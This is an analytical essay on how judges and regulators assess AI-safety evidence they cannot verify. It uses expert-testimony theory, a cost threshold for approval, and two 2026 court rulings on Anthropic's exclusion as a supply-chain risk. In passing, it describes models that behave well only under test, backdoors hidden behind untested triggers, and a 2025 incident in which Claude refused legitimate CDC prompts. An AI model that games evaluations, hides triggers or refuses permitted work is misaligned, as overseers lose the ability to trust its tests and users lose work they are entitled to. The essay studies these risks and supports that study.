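# How courts and regulators can rule on AI safety evidence they cannot check

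## The problem: deciding on technical claims one cannot check

Disputes about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now reach courts and regulators, and many depend on technical questions. A judge may have to decide whether a company's safeguards stop its model from helping someone build a weapon, or whether a model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the laboratory. Judges and regulators are rarely experts in such questions and seldom have the access or time to investigate them properly. Lawyers have argued about this problem for well over a century, mostly in connection with medicine and engineering.

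Learned Hand, later a celebrated American federal judge, gave the best-known statement of this problem in 1901. Courts call expert witnesses because jurors lack some specialised knowledge, but when two experts contradict each other, the court asks those same jurors to decide which of them is right. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018) quotes Hand's objection that it is "just because they are incompetent for such a task that the expert is ...". Earlier courts had sometimes picked jurors who knew the trade in dispute, or had called in their own skilled advisers. By Hand's time each side brought its own experts, which Hand thought an anomaly. A decade later, as a judge, Hand was still complaining that courts blundered along without neutral scientific help, in a passage that *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) uses as an epigraph.

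Experts often contradict each other in court. In *Expert Evidence*, Gross (1991) examined 529 California civil cases that went to a jury verdict in 1985 and 1986. Experts testified in 86% of them, and in 57% the two sides had opposing experts from the same general field. The suspicion that a party can buy whatever opinion it needs dates back to at least 1858, when the US Supreme Court remarked that opposite expert opinions "may be obtained in any amount" (quoted in Haack, 2003, *Trials & tribulations*).

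Taking the jury away does not help much, because judges, regulators and other officials must also rule on matters in which they are not experts. Cheng, Currier and Hampton point out in *Embracing Deference* (2023) that the same problem arises in trials without a jury, in administrative proceedings, and when a judge applies the Daubert test, the US federal rule under which a judge decides whether expert testimony is reliable enough for the jury to hear. In the Daubert litigation, a federal appeals judge conceded in 1995 that judges were "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

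### Checking the claim or checking its source

Decision-makers verify a technical claim when they check the evidence themselves, for example by rerunning a test or following a proof line by line. If they cannot do that, they can still use indirect evidence, meaning signs of reliability that a non-expert can recognize, to judge how far to trust the person making the claim.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) compares experts with eyewitnesses. A juror who did not see a crime has no independent view of who committed it, but can still learn whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Neither check requires any knowledge of the crime. Goldman asks whether listeners can make similar checks on experts, whose claims are mostly "esoteric", meaning that the listener cannot assess them.

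Some legal scholars doubt that judges and jurors can rationally choose between experts whose claims they cannot check. In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, Scott Brewer imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and a panel of a dozen non-mathematicians who hear both groups and vote. Nobody who cared about the answer would settle the matter that way, but Brewer thinks courts do something close to it. Judges and jurors fall back on credentials, reputation and demeanour, and Brewer calls the resulting choice "epistemically arbitrary" because these cues give them no real reason to believe one expert over the other. Michael Saks (2023) likewise calls credibility "more of an illusion than a solution".

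Gross was less sure that disputes between experts are a special problem. People are also poor at judging conflicts between ordinary witnesses, and Gross saw no particular reason to think that judges and jurors do worse with experts. The evidence for this is limited. A survey of more than 3,000 American criminal jury trials in the 1950s found that the judge agreed with the jury's verdict 78% of the time, and that the presence of experts did not make disagreement more likely, but a judge and jury can agree and both be wrong. Gross also thought the comparison excused the courts too easily, because they rely on whichever experts the parties have hired when they could ask other experts whom to choose, as a sensible patient asks other doctors to recommend a heart surgeon.

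### Five kinds of indirect evidence

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Later writers have mostly built on this list, and a court or regulator in an AI case has few other ways to choose between experts.

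Arguments can help even a listener who cannot fully follow them. Suppose one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never answers back. The listener cannot tell whether the answers are correct, but the pattern is some sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification because the listener infers the expert's quality from the performance, then infers from that quality that the conclusion is probably right. But a well-coached witness can be quick and fluent without knowing much, and a legal system that rewards fluency will have plenty of such witnesses.

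With the agreement of other experts, the trouble lies in counting. If a guru has a hundred followers who believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. Goldman shows this with probabilities. The weight of expert X's belief in a claim C is the ratio

P(X believes C, if C is true) / P(X believes C, if C is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the listener multiplies that ratio by the probability that Y agrees with X when C is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X when C is false. If Y would agree just as readily when X is mistaken, this second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose, for example, that X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A listener who starts at even odds should move to 80% on hearing that X believes C. If a second, equally good expert reaches the same view independently, the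 listener should move to about 94%. If the agreement comes instead from ten disciples who would follow X whether or not C is true, the listener should stay at 80%.

Courtrooms also distort how many experts appear to hold each view. Gross describes a field of a hundred psychiatrists, only one of whom believes that psychiatrists can predict who will be violent. The jury will probably hear one expert from each side, so a split of ninety-nine to one looks even. The dissenter may well also be the better witness, because they are in greater demand and have had more practice.

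Third-party appraisals include ratings, prizes and credentials such as degrees. They convey the judgement of people who know the field, but someone still has to decide whether those people are any good. Sometimes a whole field vouches for a method that does not work. Martire, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, gives the example of bitemark analysis, the matching of a wound to a suspect's teeth. Courts kept accepting it even after a council of scientific advisers to the US president concluded in 2016 that it was far from repeatable or accurate.

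Interests are often the easiest of the five to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that funding biased the results, since companies may choose to fund research on drugs that already look promising. Interests are also a poor guide when both sides have them, as they usually do in litigation. A bias that a whole research community shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, is the hardest for an outsider to spot.

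Goldman thinks a track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Some claims that only experts can assess when they are made can later be checked by anyone. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. But track records are often missing, and a juror cannot go looking for one during a trial. They are also least informative about rare events. An expert who has warned of a catastrophe that has not happened may have been wrong, or early, or right about a risk that luck or precautions prevented from materializing.

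### The objection that reading the signs takes expertise

Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024) that Goldman's list fails where people need it most. He accepts that all five items on it are real signs of reliability, but says that using them well in a long-running dispute takes the expertise that lay people lack.

Agreement among experts counts only so far as they are independent of one another, but scientists constantly, and rightly, rely on each other. They share data, accept results they could not reproduce themselves, and drop lines of research because colleagues have dropped them. To tell this healthy dependence from groupthink, one has to know how the particular field works. Climate sceptics usually accept that most climate scientists disagree with them but say that the consensus formed in the wrong way, and a lay person is badly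 placed to answer. A lay person has the same difficulty with experts' interests, because each side accuses the other of having them. On track records, Levy gives the example of a mechanic who fits new brake pads. If the pads work, the driver can tell that the mechanic is able to fit them, but not whether the car needed them.

Levy likens lay people judging expert disputes to "epistemic trespassing", in which experts pronounce on fields outside their own. If a distinguished physicist is unreliable on epidemiology, a lay person who judges a dispute between epidemiologists is unlikely to do better.

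Despite this objection, the signs of trustworthiness still help people extend trust they have already placed well. Someone who rightly trusts a national academy of sciences can use its endorsement to decide about a new claim or an unfamiliar expert. But someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions will apply the same signs just as carefully and end up further astray. Since lay people cannot get much better at reading the signs, Levy proposes improving the signs themselves so that they match actual reliability more closely. Commerce provides a precedent, since trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules took over the role of personal reputation when buyers could no longer know every seller.

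The objection is strong for a private citizen reading about climate change or vaccines, but weaker for a court or a regulator. Levy's examples are long-running disputes in which the dishonest side has had years to obscure every sign of who is reliable, and some AI disputes are too new for that to have happened. More importantly, public bodies have powers that a citizen lacks. A court can order a party to hand over documents, put witnesses under oath and appoint its own expert, and a regulator can often set the terms on which a company must produce its evidence. Courts and regulators can therefore do some of the repair work that Levy recommends. But these powers don't enable a judge to assess the science, and somebody still has to choose the court's expert.

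### Why AI safety evidence is harder than most

Hand's puzzle applies to any technical field. Evidence about AI safety has further features that make it hard for even experts to check.

The developer of an advanced AI model controls what outsiders can examine, whereas either side in a dispute about a car can buy one and crash it. The developer usually holds the training records and the results of its internal tests. Often it alone holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Outsiders can send requests to the finished product, but they may have no way to examine the model with its safeguards removed, or to find out which tests the company ran and chose not to publish. The people who know a model best also tend to work for the company that sells it, so they have an interest in how a dispute about it is decided.

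Courts and regulators also need to know how far a test result applies beyond the conditions tested. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI tests with crash tests. US rules call for crash tests mainly at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h). The force on a car is its mass times its deceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at that speed should also protect them at lower ones. One test can therefore support conclusions about many other crashes. Nobody has a comparable theory for the neural networks behind current AI, which learn whatever statistical patterns in their training data are useful.

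Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. A regulator writes a set of test requests, and the toy refuses every dangerous one and answers every safe one. By accident, all the dangerous requests in the set contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy that has only learned to refuse whenever it hears "help" would pass, then answer a child who asks for bomb-making instructions without using the word. A single bad answer in testing is enough to show that a danger exists, but a perfect score does not rule one out. In their view, full disclosure of the training data and the design would not solve this, because nobody can work out the model's rules from its weights.

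Their further claim, that no benchmark of any size can indicate how a model will behave in future, is too strong. If testers draw 3,000 requests at random from real use and find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that kind of use is below about one in a thousand. This bound stops applying when use changes, and it does not cover attackers who deliberately search for requests that make the model fail. For a product that handles ten million requests a day, it would still allow up to ten thousand failures daily. Such a figure can reassure a regulator who worries about frequent, minor errors, but it offers very little reassurance about a single catastrophic misuse.

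Unlike a bridge, an AI model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. The text it receives in a test may contain clues that it is a test, such as a tidy scenario or a company that does not exist. A model that can pick up on such clues might behave well in tests but not elsewhere. If it did, even many good results would be weak evidence.

Finally, test results go out of date quickly. A result describes one version of a model with particular safeguards and tools around it. Developers replace models within months and adjust them in between, and users keep finding ways to get more out of an unchanged model. A lawsuit can easily last longer than the product it is about. These changes also weaken track records, the source that Goldman rated highest, because a good record with one model may not carry over to the next.

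### Who loses when the question stays open

Courts and agencies must sometimes rule before the science is clear, and the law has ways of doing so. The burden of proof determines which side loses if a question stays unresolved, and the standard of proof sets how probable a claim must be before the decision-maker may act on it. Dillon explains that a party that wants to call an expert in a US federal court must show by a "preponderance" of proof, meaning more likely than not, that the person is qualified. That party bears the burden and the standard is anything above 50%, so if the judge remains exactly undecided, the expert does not testify. In *Larson v. Jo Ann Cab Corp*, however, a federal appeals court doubted that most jurors clearly understand "preponderance", which it described as only a Latinate way of saying "weigh more".

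Decision-makers can also defer, which means accepting another body's judgement on a question, within limits, without checking it themselves. Courts often defer to specialist agencies, partly because statutes tell them to and partly because most judges are generalists. How far they may do so is disputed in the United States. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means and need not accept an agency's reasonable reading of it. McGinnis and Pillari (2026) distinguish between treating an agency's view as information, to be weighed by how persuasive its reasoning is, and giving it extra weight because the agency holds it. They argue that giving it extra weight is unlawful when interpreting a statute.

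Whether an AI model is dangerous is mainly a question of fact, and courts have more room to defer on such questions. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, in the *George Mason Law Review*, favours "hard-look" review, in which the court asks whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision, but leaves the technical judgement to the agency. The line that McGinnis and Pillari draw is hard to apply to technical questions when the judge cannot follow the science. To give an agency's view only the weight its reasons deserve, the judge must be able to weigh those reasons, so Hand's puzzle remains.

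Where should the standard of proof sit for an AI system that needs approval? One answer starts from the costs of getting it wrong. Let p be the probability, in the decision-maker's eyes, that the system is dangerous. Let H be the harm from wrongly approving a dangerous system and L the loss from wrongly blocking a safe one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Approval then has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Approval is the better choice when

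p × H < (1 − p) × L,

and adding p × L to both sides and dividing by H + L turns this into

p < L / (H + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If wrongly approving is fifty times as bad as wrongly blocking, so that H = 50 and L = 1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The decision-maker should then refuse even a system that is 95% likely to be safe, because its 5% chance of being unsafe is above the threshold.

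A threshold this low makes it hard to approve a system when experts disagree. Suppose the developer's expert puts the probability of danger at 1% and the opposing expert puts it at 10%. A decision-maker who trusts them equally arrives at 5.5% and blocks the system. To approve it, the decision-maker would have to give the developer's expert about 89% of the weight, and it is hard to see what indirect evidence would justify favoring one of two qualified people that heavily. The result also depends heavily on H, which is at least as hard to estimate as p. The threshold rises to about 17% if H is 5 and falls to 0.2% if H is 500, so an opponent who persuades the decision-maker that the possible harm is enormous hardly needs to argue about the probability.

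The formula also assumes that the only choices are to approve or to block, but most regulators and many courts have others. They can order more tests. At a 5% probability of danger, with H = 50 and L = 1, approving has an expected loss of 2.5 and blocking one of 0.95, so a test that settled the question would be worth up to 0.95. Real tests settle less, so they are worth less. Regulators and courts can also impose conditions, such as a release to a limited group of users. If that cut the possible harm from 50 to 10, the threshold would rise to about 9% and the same system would pass, provided the restriction did not give up too much of the benefit. Or they can wait, which makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible and better evidence is coming. But waiting can hurt people other than the developer, because those who would have gained from a safe system go without it, and a competitor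 may release something similar that nobody has examined.

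## Two courts on whether Anthropic could alter a deployed model

In 2026 two American courts considered whether the government could treat Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, as a threat to military computer systems. They ruled a month apart and reached opposite results. Both cases raised the technical question of whether Anthropic could disable, change or corrupt Claude while the military was relying on it. To answer it, the judges had only written records and the lawyers' arguments.

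### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms always prohibited using these models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI. The Department maintained that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

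On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each declaration in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Three appeals judges on the D.C. Circuit in Washington decided the second, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

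| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Finding the Secretary must make | exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | the same |
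| Result | set aside, 27 August | upheld 2 to 1, 25 September |

The question of whether Anthropic could alter Claude has two parts. The first is whether the company has access after deployment, so that it can switch off or change the copy of Claude on a military system. The second is its influence through training, which every developer uses to shape how each new version behaves before the customer receives it. The parties disagreed about whether Anthropic might use that influence to enforce its two prohibitions or to hide something harmful, and whether the Department would notice.

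### Unanswered declarations in California

The government's technical case came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Department had crossed one of Anthropic's red lines. He also called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and feared it would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

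In sworn declarations, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector answered that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot update a model the way a software company updates a program. It has to train a new one, which the Department then installs in place of the old one. The Department and outside cloud providers first test each version with prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores the risk of prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot interrupt the model.

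The government produced no evidence against any of this. Both sides had asked for summary judgment, which a judge may grant without a trial when there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. A party has to produce evidence to show such a dispute, and assertions alone are not enough. Michael's memorandum did not explain, even in outline, how a backdoor would work, and the government's lawyers did not claim that the memorandum put the declarations in doubt. They eventually wrote that real-time access to deployed models was not the Department's "true concern". Lin could therefore treat Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed without working out how Claude is built.

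Both witnesses worked for Anthropic and had an interest in the outcome. Their declarations should still carry considerable weight on whether Anthropic could access the model, because the Department and its contractors ran the computers, could look for an outside connection, and had every reason to report one. The declarations are weaker evidence about what training might have put into the model, because the Department could hold a complete copy of the weights and still learn little from them.

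By the summer, the government's argument had shifted to that point. Its lawyers said that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version with hard-to-detect flaws. Lin replied that the Department tests every version and decides when to install it, and that the government did not claim its audit of the existing technology had found any tampering. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

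That concession hurt the government's case most. If the Department replaces Claude with another opaque model, it reduces its risk only by the difference in risk between the two, so it needed some reason to think Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to commit sabotage. The only reason it gave was a loss of trust, which Michael had attributed largely to the company's public statements. Lin's point about testing is less convincing. The talking toy in the previous section passed every test and was still unsafe, and a developer who wanted to hide a flaw would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try. Lin accepted the tests as sufficient because the government submitted no evidence that they were not.

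### Judging the decision by its paperwork

Lin also applied the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, the basis of the hard-look review described in the previous section. An agency fails it by relying on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignoring an important part of the problem, or giving an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Department of Commerce v. New York*, courts have also rejected explanations the agency contrived afterwards. A judge with no technical training can do much of this review because it mostly involves comparing dates and documents.

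The timing seemed to weaken the government's case. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, before Michael finished the risk analysis on the Monday, and the formal decision followed on the Tuesday. The only earlier document offered in support, a contractor's due-diligence report, contained no evidence of the risks that the Department claimed. Lin found that no supply-chain concern had been recorded before that week, despite years of dealings with Anthropic that included an 18-month security vetting.

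The Department's reasons also changed. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. Lin counted the change as evidence that the stated reasons were not the real ones. That inference calls for some caution, because courts should not discourage honest officials from dropping a claim when they find they have misunderstood a technology. But the Department kept its conclusion after losing the main argument for it, and relied instead on a concern that had been secondary in Michael's memorandum.

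The Department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were not available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. The six letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that § 3252 requires. The Department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the task, but he did not say that the Department had changed the rule.

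Such steps matter when the court cannot check the science, because they are supposed to ensure that someone qualified, and at some distance from the dispute, has already checked it. Advance notice can also help catch mistakes. In Lin's view, Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding about access if the Department had asked before it acted.

### What the government did while claiming to be afraid

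Finally, Lin considered whether the government had acted consistently. At the February meeting, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin thought none of this fitted a genuine fear that the company was a saboteur.

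The reasoning has the same form as Goldman's ratio for expert agreement. To use invented numbers, suppose an official who feared sabotage would offer the supplier a new contract the next day 10% of the time, and an official who was using the label as leverage would do so 60% of the time. A judge who began at even odds should then put the chance that the official feared sabotage at about 14%. Further incidents add less evidence than they seem to if they all come from one negotiating strategy. The calculation also concerns only what the official believed, and the danger could exist even if the official was insincere about it.

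The Department may have had a more innocent reason to keep negotiating. If it feared the contract terms rather than the company itself, an agreement would have removed the danger. But the government weakened this explanation by arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. The talks over Mythos are weaker evidence than Michael's email, because other officials held them and the work was defensive cybersecurity.

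Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded § 3252, and that the designation was arbitrary. Any of the three main grounds would have been enough for the relief she ordered, according to *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), in the National Law Review. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his own powers, and stressed that the Department could choose any AI supplier.

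### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the government under § 4713. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the ruling, reports that the government had by then abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority's decision did not depend on that claim. Anthropic said it had no back door or kill switch, and the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). A military that wants up-to-date AI must keep accepting new models, and each one reflects its developer's choices.

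Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. Read this way, § 4713 covers a company that trains its model to refuse a task. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

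The D.C. Circuit took its facts about training from Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic had said that it had blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and that it trains Claude on a "constitution", a set of written principles about matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. A party's admissions against its own interest are among the safer kinds of evidence for a non-expert to rely on, and Lin had relied on the government's concessions in the same way. These admissions establish that Anthropic can and does train Claude to refuse some requests, but not whether it would train Claude Gov to refuse the two uses that its contract prohibited.

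The two courts seem to contradict each other on whether Anthropic could alter a deployed model. Lin recorded as undisputed that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (both quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Both judges can be right if Lin meant the copy already installed and Katsas meant the next one. A trained refusal is much easier to find than a hidden backdoor, because testers can ask the model to do the tasks they care about, but the model might still refuse in a situation that no tester thought of.

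As evidence of that risk, the majority noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The California record describes an incident of this kind in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version, Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that anyone suspected bad faith. The incident supports the worry that safety training can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work, but it is not evidence of sabotage. The worry is also weaker for Claude Gov, which operated under fewer restrictions.

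The majority also relied on a dispute about a military operation abroad, which was, according to media reports in the record, the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation, and Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. In the California case, it was undisputed that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The D.C. Circuit thought the dispute had still left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

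At the hearing in May, Katsas had raised a broader concern that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Any language model that replaced Claude would also be unpredictable, so the concern counts against Anthropic in particular only when combined with the company's readiness to restrict what customers do.

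Finally, the majority said that courts owe the Department "more deference" on questions that involve national security assessments. The judges had also deferred in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September they held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job, and that Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic instead of conducting a slow and costly inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

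There is a good case for deferring to the Department on how bad a failure would be, the H in the previous section's formula. The Department knows far more than a court about what happens when a system fails in combat, and its own people suffer the consequences. But this knowledge gives it no special insight into p, the probability that Anthropic's training would cause a failure, and Michael had already been wrong on a closely related point about how the technology worked.

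### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson disagreed about the statute's meaning. She argued that because the list begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", the general phrase at its end, "otherwise manipulate", should cover only similar acts of deliberate subversion by deception. In her view, Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind, and a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract is not one of them. The majority answered that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent. The statute also uses the word in a list of effects that includes merely denying a function.

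Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor that can and will enforce restrictions the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Under her interpretation, the Department would have needed evidence of planned deception, and Anthropic's open statements about its training would not have provided it.

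### How much the statutes explain

The two statutes' definitions explain much of the difference between the rulings. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under § 3252, so the same majority would probably have agreed that Anthropic was not an "adversary" planning sabotage. If the majority's reading of § 4713 had bound Lin, she would have had to accept that ordinary safety training can count as manipulation. Deference played little part, because the majority interpreted the statute independently, as *Loper Bright* requires.

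The courts also differed on matters unrelated to the definitions. Both laws require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Hegseth made both findings on the same day, relying on Michael's analysis. Lin looked for signs that someone had weighed the alternatives, found only boilerplate and ruled the finding unlawful. The D.C. Circuit found it enough that a clean break was a reasonable choice. The courts applied the same test to largely the same evidence, so their rulings most likely differed because of how far each was willing to trust the Secretary.

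The courts also disagreed about motive, which both had to consider under the First Amendment. Lin read the continued negotiations as a sign that the Department did not really fear Anthropic. The majority read the Department's continued interest in the company's business as a sign that it was not punishing Anthropic's views, according to a summary of the ruling in the National Law Review. Both inferences are reasonable, because an agency that keeps seeking a contract probably doesn't think the supplier is a saboteur and probably isn't acting purely out of anger at what the supplier has said. In Lin's view, officials were pursuing a private deal and a public punishment at the same time. She found that speech was a substantial motive, so she required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The majority saw no causal link between the speech and the exclusion.

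The two courts were judging somewhat different acts. Lin's case included the announcements of 27 February, which contained insults and a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors that the government admitted had no legal basis. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Department's supply chain, and a narrower measure is easier to defend as a response to risk. It also had a later record, which showed that the Department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority concluded that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, whereas Lin thought a hearing beforehand might have changed the decision.

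### If the losing side had been right

If the government was right that Anthropic could hide a dangerous flaw in a future version of Claude, Lin's method would probably have missed the danger. The method depends on the government producing evidence, which an agency may fail to do because nobody there understands the model well enough or because the company holds the proof. Secrecy is a less likely reason here, since § 3252 lets the Department limit disclosure and the Department put its whole record on the public docket.

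A company could exploit the method by swearing confidently to things that only its own staff can check. An agency could exploit it by writing a longer memorandum, getting the right official's signature and adding a paragraph on alternatives, without making its risk assessment more accurate. But a mistake would have done limited damage, because Lin left the Department free to stop using Claude. The main gap was subcontractors' use of Claude. The government said its ordinary purchasing powers could not deal with that risk, but Lin thought they probably could.

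Even if Anthropic was right that Claude Gov was dependable and contained nothing hidden, this could not have changed the result under the D.C. Circuit's method. Under that method, training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation and the Secretary decides how serious the risk is, so a dependable model and an undependable one can both be excluded. The National Law Review summary points out that the same reasoning could apply to a software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying.

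An agency can take advantage of this by replacing a claim that others can check with one that they cannot. In both courts, the Department moved from a claim that Anthropic had a connection to military computers, which could be checked, to a claim about a version of Claude that did not exist yet, which nobody could examine. It lost in California and won in Washington. The majority could fairly say that its task was to keep the Secretary within the law, and that correcting a lawful but mistaken purchasing decision is up to the Department. But the Department's internal review left the question with Hegseth, who had announced his answer before anyone wrote the analysis.

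### Where the cases stand

The exclusion under § 4713 remains in force, so the Department can still require contractors to remove Claude from its work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

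Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one is more likely than usual because of the dissent and the conflict with the California court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November.

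In California, Lin made her earlier temporary order permanent and refused to delay it. The government had appealed the temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After that ruling, the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case.

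## Replacing the safety question with another: Musk v. OpenAI and California v. OpenAI

A judge or jury can often avoid deciding whether an AI system is safe by deciding what the company promised, what it told the public, what it knew, or whether it followed its own procedures. They can answer these questions from documents and testimony without understanding how the system works. Judge Lin took this approach when she compared the dates on the Department of War's papers. Two lawsuits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rely on it much more heavily.

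Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, and he later added Microsoft, a major investor, as a defendant. He said they had taken a charity that was supposed to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit and turned it into a business. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, so safety mattered only as part of what OpenAI had allegedly committed itself to. The jury had to decide what OpenAI had committed itself to and whether it had kept to it.

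### What Stuart Russell could tell the jury

Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as their expert on AI. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed Russell's four opinions. The first was that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, and the second was that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to understand and control it better. The third was that companies and governments have strong incentives, despite the risks, to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. The fourth was that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately.

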